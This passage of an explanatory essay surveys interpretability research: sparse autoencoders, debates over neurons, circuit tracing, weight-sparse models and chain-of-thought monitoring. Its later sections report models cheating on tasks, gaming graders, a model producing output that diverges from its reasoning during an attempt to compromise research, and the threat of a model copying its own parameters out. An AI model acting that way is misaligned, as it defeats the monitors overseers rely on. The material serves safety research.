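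loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the total activity of all the features multiplied by a constant λ that the researchers choose. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could spread every input over thousands of features and rebuild it perfectly without separating anything. Researchers also limit the length of the arrows, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making every feature weaker and every arrow longer.

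One side effect of the penalty is that the autoencoder slightly understates the strength of every concept it finds. If an input contains only concept A at strength 1, and the autoencoder has found A's arrow, then setting the feature to f gives a loss of (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the feature's value is 0.95 instead of 1.

A worse problem arises if A and B often occur together. Recording them as two features of strength 1 adds 2λ to the loss. But in the triangle the sum of their arrows also has length 1, so one extra feature for "A and B" can describe the same input while adding only λ. Training then favours the combined feature, even if the model uses A and B as separate concepts, because the loss favours short descriptions of the activations, which may not match the concepts the model uses.

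After training, researchers label a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active. They can also steer the model by fixing a feature at a chosen level and feeding the altered activations back into the network. If a feature labelled "French" really has that role, raising it should push the model towards French.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2023 experiments used a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. In May 2024 the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then its mid-sized commercial model, by training autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. There were too many features to label by hand, so Anthropic had Claude read the passages that activated them and propose labels.

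One feature was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal level, Claude mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. When asked about its physical form, it said it was the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to this version for a day.

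Steering is better evidence than a label because it shows that changing a feature changes the output, while a label shows only that the feature is active when some subject comes up. But the demonstration set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range the network uses, so it is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strength.

The researchers also found features for deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and warned against reading too much into them. A deception feature may be active because the model is processing a story about a liar, so its activity does not by itself show that the model is lying.

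The collection also had large gaps. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The rebuilt activations accounted for only around two thirds of the variation in the real ones. Claude could name every London borough, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Amodei later estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Anyone who searched the collection for a particular fault and didn't find it could not have known whether the model lacked the fault or the collection was missing a feature for it.

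### Tests that went against autoencoders

A collection of features can look convincing without being useful, so researchers began to compare autoencoders with simpler methods. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported one such comparison, in which classifiers had to detect harmful requests, including jailbreaks, from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. One was a probe, a simple classifier that the team trained on the raw activations with labelled examples. The others could use only an autoencoder's features.

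The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and a detector using any single feature could not even fit the examples it was trained on. If the features were the model's real concepts, detectors built from them should have done better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because they would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the raw numbers. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat, and training them on conversations closed about half the gap. These results contributed to the team's decision to give autoencoders less priority.

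Other groups have also found that methods trained on labelled examples often beat autoencoders at detecting properties and at steering. This advantage matters most where labelled examples are plentiful, as they are for harmful requests. A company has no examples of a fault that nobody has thought of, but an autoencoder doesn't need labels. DeepMind's results therefore don't rule out using autoencoders to suggest what to look for, though a collection with so many gaps will miss a lot.

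A second experiment cast doubt on the scores that researchers had used to judge autoencoders. A group trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models whose parameters the group had replaced with random numbers. A random network has no learned concepts to find. Yet in many settings the two sets of autoencoders got similar scores for rebuilding activations and for how well automatic labels predicted when a feature would be active.

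One likely explanation is that text has plenty of structure before any network processes it. A random network still turns the same token into the same numbers, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "the" and an automatic labeller can describe it perfectly. The group found features in the trained models that clearly came from learned computation, but the average scores did not distinguish these from features that reflected the text. Researchers who had cited high scores as evidence of success therefore needed to repeat the comparison with a random network.

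### Cammarata's return to the neuron

If superposition is real, researchers have to accept these difficulties, because they can't study a network whose neurons mix unrelated concepts until they have a way to separate them. Cammarata now denies that the concepts were mixed. He attributes the appearance of unrelated concepts in one neuron mostly to bad tools, faults in the design of early networks, and researchers giving up too soon on finding a common meaning.

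He began with the cat-and-car neuron. The images that activated it all contained a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. People can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact, so an explanation like this deserves more weight if it predicts new cases. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

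He then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense, but he found that 99–100% of those in the retrained version were easy to interpret. Under the theory of superposition, a smaller network should pack its concepts more tightly, so he also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, where the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. He saw no sign that neurons in the smaller ones combined unrelated things.

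Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still seem to have several meanings acquired them through a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron expands during training from the first thing it detects to neighbouring ones, and then from those to others. One neuron in a language model started by detecting the letters "iy", expanded to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic. Superposition would make the combination arbitrary, since it puts two meanings in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas in recursive generalization one meaning led to the other during training.

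The essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, describes another neuron, in a frontier language model, that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture of inputs, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

These examples make a good case that researchers often gave up too early. They do not rule out superposition, since the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied did store unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and claims only that networks work by generalization nearly everywhere, enough that researchers can study neurons directly.

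### What the figure of 90% counts

Based on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates in the essay that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

The simplest kind of neuron turns negative totals into zero, so it can only be off or on to some degree. A neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two sums, g and u, from the residual stream and combines them:

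activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU(g) is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. These two extremes are the neuron's poles. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the residual stream, so the positive pole adds w and the negative pole subtracts it. The two poles can respond to quite different text. A neuron that detects different things at its two poles is counted as two poles, each with a single function.

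Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is solid but overstated in places, points out that the 90% figure and the earlier figure of about 2% measure different things. The 2% was for whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, while the 90% is for poles in a much larger and newer model. The standard also changed. In 2023 a description had to closely predict a neuron's activation on each token, whereas the 2026 audit tested whether a pole had one main job, allowing for small related offshoots. Press reports compared the two figures as though researchers had gone from reading almost no neurons to reading nearly all of them.

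One of Cammarata's examples shows how much the standard matters. A neuron fires strongly for the Titanic, and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. The audit counts this as one job with some offshoots. In the 2023 test, the description "the Titanic" would have predicted no activity for steam engines, which would have lowered the neuron's score. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on how the auditor treats weak activations and what the auditor regards as one thing. He says he left the number out of a draft and put it back because early readers felt lost without one.

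Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model is the same, and a sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a looser standard rather than from chance or newer models having neurons that are easier to interpret. The figures don't show how much the tools and the standard each contributed.

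### The companion paper and Anthropic's experiments

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper promised in the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. The 90% figure came from a different model. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors, all at Goodfire, so the paper adds measurements to his case but is not an independent check.

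The first experiment tested how many activations matter. On each run of the model, the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers, and the model's average penalty for predicting the next token rose by only 2.9%. If the penalty had been 2, for example, the typical probability it gave to the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. So researchers may be able to ignore most weak activations when explaining ordinary behaviour. However, switching off weak activations could remove a rare behaviour, such as one that appears in one of every 10,000 responses, while barely changing the average penalty.

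The team then traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped the neuron's uses into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

They also tested whether descriptions of neurons could be used to make predictions, which helps guard against explanations invented after the fact. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and another model then had to make predictions from that description.

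- With the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The team switched a neuron off and put in its place activations that a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- From the description, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

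The first result is weaker than it sounds, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. The neuron would then have fired in only about 2% of the passages the judge picked out. The second result shows that a short description captures about three quarters of what a neuron contributes when it fires strongly. The third result is impressive, because a wrong description would be unlikely to lead to record activations.

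Two weeks later, work from Anthropic's fellows programme supported the return to neurons with a different kind of evidence. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, where earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's.

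In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This measurement doesn't count neurons that add unrelated concepts on different occasions, so it doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron is also still a poor gauge, since a researcher who sees it fire can tell that the model is likely to produce "John" but not which John.

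In the same post, Shone and Dunlap examined two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that models seemed to represent a concept differently from layer to layer, so a label from one layer would not help in the next. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They agreed with earlier work that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

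Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested neurons on practical tasks, much as DeepMind had done with autoencoders. Neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Neurons therefore have the same weakness in detection as autoencoders, but using them doesn't require training a second network.

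Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine "unlearning", a kind of training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A developer who relied on the model's wrong answers in a test would have thought the knowledge was gone. This is a practical reason to look inside a model before release, whether 70% or 90% of its neurons have one job.

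### What labels on neurons leave out

The essay caused great excitement, including at OpenAI, where Dean Ball thought the day of its publication might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. Interpretability specialists were less enthusiastic, according to a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He objected that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still seem to have more than one.

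Christopher Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Both men commented on the essay before the companion paper appeared. The paper's predictive tests partly answer the charge that the claim about neurons is a hunch. They do less to address the underlying problems, because a developer wants to know what a model will do, and a list of labelled neurons does not provide that.

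Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, *Media Monitor* reports. Cammarata's figure of 90% is so much higher because the two men are counting different things. Someone could know the main job of nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the neurons compute together. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Hilton's figure is a rough judgement, since there is no agreed unit for measuring how much of a network researchers understand.

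According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that researchers may be able to explain part of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The labels "pointed object" and "sock" would be correct but would not alarm an inspector.

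Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. That may well be true of ordinary behaviour, but in a safety inspection even a small unexplained remainder matters. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the 2–4% not yet understood would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and an inspector would have no reason to assume that the dangerous computations were elsewhere.

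## Tracing how a model reaches an answer

Even a complete and correct list of the concepts active in a model would not show how the model uses them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. Researchers at the company described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested "visual disturbances", a sensible question if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model might have arrived at that diagnosis first and then chosen a symptom that would confirm it, or it might only have learned that texts about pregnancy and headaches often mention eyesight. A feature for pre-eclampsia could be active in both cases, so researchers also need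 to know how features affect one another.

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of computation. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits through a language model in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the medical case, the researchers found that the model did use pre-eclampsia as an intermediate step. When they suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model's first choice changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of trouble in the gallbladder or bile ducts.

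### Building a readable copy

Anthropic's team thought neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpreted, a view Cammarata later disputed, so it trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to replace them. The transcoder takes the input to a layer's neurons and predicts their output. A sparse autoencoder would not have been enough, because it describes the activations at one point without showing how the model computes the next ones. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

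The copy is rough. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, though the test left out the easiest prompts. The researchers therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt they study. At every layer, they measure the gap between the transcoder's output and the real neurons' output, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that both reach the answer in the same way.

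### Drawing the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected copy arrives at one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge shows how much one node adds to another:

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature and wₛₜ is the weight of the connection. With the neurons replaced and attention held fixed, these contributions add up. A feature becomes active if the total exceeds its threshold.

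The prompt in the Dallas example was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppose the model has a feature that makes it more likely to output "Austin" and another that does the same for "Sacramento". With invented numbers, the edges might look like this:

| Source feature | Activation | Weight to "say Austin" | Edge | Weight to "say Sacramento" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
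| Texas | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Say a capital | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.1 | | 0.6 |

Austin wins by 2.1 to 0.6, and 57% of its total comes from Texas.

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer. To calculate a node's influence, the program converts the edges arriving at each node into shares, multiplies the shares along each path to the answer, and adds up the results. If Dallas supplies 80% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 57% of the input to "say Austin", then Dallas has 46% of the influence on "say Austin" through Texas. Its direct edge adds 14%, for a total of 60%. According to Ameisen and colleagues, pruning usually removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.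 Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers group those with similar roles by hand, such as several features that all concern Texas.

### Testing the Texas step

In Haiku's graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, and the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features promoted "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin". The model therefore looks up the state and relies on a learned association at the same time.

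The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups, then tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something else.

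In the most telling test, the researchers swapped Texas for California inside the model. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the model's features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. In the invented example, suppose California has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to "say Sacramento". With Texas at zero, Austin falls to 0.9 and Sacramento rises to 1.8, so the model should answer "Sacramento". Haiku did answer "Sacramento". If its original answer had come entirely from the direct link between Dallas and Austin, it would still have answered "Austin" after the swap. Swaps with places that are not US states also changed the answer, but the researchers had to activate those features more strongly.

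A weaker test could mislead. With the same numbers, if the researchers had set Texas to zero and added nothing, Austin would still have scored higher, 0.9 to 0.6, because of the direct link. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values before the answer changed. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also note that the first link in a chain is nearly certain to respond as expected, since the experiment uses the same connection weights as the graph. Effects further along the chain are better evidence, especially effects on the model's answer. The Sacramento result is therefore good evidence that the Texas step is real, but it doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes from that step and how much from the association.

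Tracing can also uncover steps that researchers had not expected. When Haiku was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had assumed that the model would improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". The finished couplet alone would not have shown whether the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

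### What the graphs leave out

These are successful cases, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, an engineer who wanted to know why an agent deleted a backup would usually not get an answer.

One cause is the error terms, which have edges going out but none coming in, so a researcher who follows the graph back to one can go no further. For Haiku, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 22%. In one case, someone used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku to write malware. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. This failure matters because jailbreaks often use strange text.

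Fixed attention patterns cause another gap in the graph. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph links this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show how the model found the word that had followed "Aunt" before. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the text after option B but does not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer.

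A feature can also matter because it stays inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model made something up, researchers may have to ask why these features were inactive, but an attribution graph normally includes only active features. The team found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

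Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss the computation that matters in a safety investigation, and that finding nothing should reduce suspicion only modestly. Suppose an inspector thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the method detects a quarter of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 8%.

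### From one prompt to the whole model

Each graph explains one token on one prompt. There is some evidence that the two-step procedure for capitals is more general. Haiku used it for Oakland as well as Dallas, and *ADAG* (2026) reports a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. But the graph for Dallas cannot show what the model will do with an obscure town.

The weights between features are partly the same for every prompt, so in principle researchers could map the copy's connections once and use that map for every prompt. Interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly any two have some connection, and a connection between features that are never active together can have a large weight but no effect. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never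 active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Researchers can filter out these connections, but the filter depends on the sample, so a connection that matters only on a rare input would look like interference.

Features can also be too narrow to describe a general mechanism. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature would be active in all of them, but no feature was.

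The researchers came closest to a general account with addition. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku works out that a sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5, while others estimate the total, and together they give 95. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The team also examined connections between features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and most of the connections made sense. This worked because researchers can list every such sum and see exactly when each feature is active, whereas they cannot list every request to a chatbot. Even with addition, they had mislabelled several features when they relied only on examples of text.

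### How far automation has reduced the work

Labelling a graph is slow. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, not counting all the follow-up tests. Anthropic said it takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, whereas current models can write thousands of words of reasoning. Anthropic described the release of the tools for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), and other researchers soon tried to automate the labelling. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a language model writes four or five variations on a prompt, such as one with a different city, to help interpret the features in the prompt's graph.

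*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used a simpler procedure, in which GPT-5 mini described each feature and then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the procedure found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the other three graphs, it missed features for that step, and the third graph had no such features. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

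They then labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had another model pick out the most interesting. They looked at ten of these themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model had written anything about water, apparently because it was about to name a fork of a river. Labelling 1,000 graphs automatically costs about $50, at 5 cents each. Doing it by hand would take a person at least half a year of full-time work, since each graph takes one to two hours.

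This is a large saving, but only on one part of the work. Patel and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and in the test on capitals they knew in advance which step to look for. On arithmetic, their labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. More efficient labeling also doesn't address error terms or missing attention, and someone still has to design experiments to test whether an interesting graph is right.

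### Training models with fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid the need for a copy by training models whose own connections are readable. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every parameter is nonzero, so each neuron reads from almost the whole residual stream. The researchers instead set most parameters to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest values in each table of parameters, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one parameter in 1,000 remained.

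The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers froze the circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance collapsed, which showed that the model depended on the circuit.

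The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation has to close, an attention step uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second neuron.

Researchers used their understanding of a model's circuit for closing lists to predict how it would handle inputs they had not tried. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. In a simplified version, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in fifty tokens give only 0.04, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The researchers wrote long nested lists,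 and the model failed to close them correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers knew where to look for this failure because they understood the mechanism, and good results on short lists would not have pointed them to it.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser makes it easier to read but worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Three of the simplest-looking circuits each took a researcher about a day, and in harder tasks some nodes still had several functions.

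### Why a readable small model does not explain a released one

Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never match the best dense ones, and that fully interpreting a frontier model with their method will not be feasible. Researchers can still use a small sparse model to find things to look for in a released one, as they did with the long lists. But two models can reach the same answers by different procedures, so researchers have to test an explanation of one again on the other.

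The team began to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. When the researchers changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers. For frontier models, the team suggests building a sparse counterpart for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take far less computing power than covering everything the model does, but the researchers would have to choose the behaviour in advance.

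A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether single parameters can be explained on their own, using the OpenAI team's sparse coding model among others. A substantial share of the nonzero parameters in the sparse models could be explained this way, but far fewer could in dense models, the kind that companies release.

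## Reading a model's reasoning in words

It can take a researcher hours to trace how a model produced one token of an answer, but a person or another model can read thousands of words of a chain of thought in minutes. An engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a backup would naturally start by reading its chain of thought.

How much the engineer learns depends on whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the deletion. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Its monitorability is how reliably a reader can use it to detect a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. A chain of thought can leave out most of the steps behind an answer and still make cheating obvious, so it can be useful to a monitor without being completely faithful.

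### Why models write their reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that on hard enough tasks, a model must write out its reasoning. Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and can only return to an earlier layer through the text. A model with 100 layers can therefore do at most 100 layer calculations in sequence before it produces a token. That token then becomes input to the first layer, and the next round begins. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model can do up to 100,000 layer calculations in sequence.

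Models use the chain of thought as working memory for long problems. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expect many of the most dangerous tasks to need long planning. Copying a model's parameters out of a company unnoticed is one example. Some of that planning would have to appear in the chain of thought, but the rest could stay in the activations. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a backup with a single command, also need hardly any planning.

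Models also tend to write down their reasoning even when a task doesn't require it. Before cheating on a task or manipulating data, they often write something like "Let's hack". This makes monitoring useful on easier tasks too, but further training could remove this tendency.

Training puts less pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good than to make its answers look good. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the final answer, so a model that plans to cheat gains nothing directly by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought.

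Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read an agent's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. How accurate the monitor must be depends on what happens after a flag. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions and the agent tries again each time, the developer pays for about 5% more computing. If a person has to review every flag, an agent that takes a million harmless actions a day leaves people with 50,000 false alarms to review daily.

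### What the text can leave out

Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Suppose a model picks C on 20 of 100 questions without the hint and on 70 with it, so the hint accounts for about 50 answers. If only 15 chains of thought mention using it, that is roughly 30% of the answers the hint changed.

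Chen and colleagues ran hint experiments in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which Korbak and colleagues cite, along with other papers, as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete. These experiments show that a model's plausible argument for an answer may have little to do with why it chose that answer. The results are weaker evidence about long, difficult tasks, because following a hint takes so little reasoning that the model doesn't need to write any of it down.

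An easier approach is to have a language model grade the written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A developer can track these scores from one model to the next and notice if the reasoning turns into gibberish or starts skipping steps. But a clear and complete argument would score well on both even if the model made it up after reaching its answer.

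A model's reasoning sometimes reveals more than its output. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, when Claude Mythos Preview continued an attempt already under way to compromise research, it was much more likely than earlier Claude models to produce output that did not match its chain of thought, which a monitor that saw only the output would have missed.

### The warning that the window could close

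Korbak and colleagues called the chain of thought a "fragile" opportunity and described several ways in which developers could lose it:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in readable English. With enough of it, the text could drift into a private shorthand.
- Developers might train the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. The model could then learn to write reasoning that looks good.
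- Training on the answers can affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.
- New designs could let a model reason for longer in its activations, without writing anything.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure how well their models' chains of thought can be monitored, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier snapshot. The paper does not recommend showing chains of thought to all users. Doing so would let users report problems, but it would also put companies under pressure to train the reasoning to look harmless.

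### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In OpenAI's standard tests, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and OpenAI checks its answer against the known truth. The tests come in three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
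- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome tests check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code games the grader.

In its simplest form, the score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

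Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought. More of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length.

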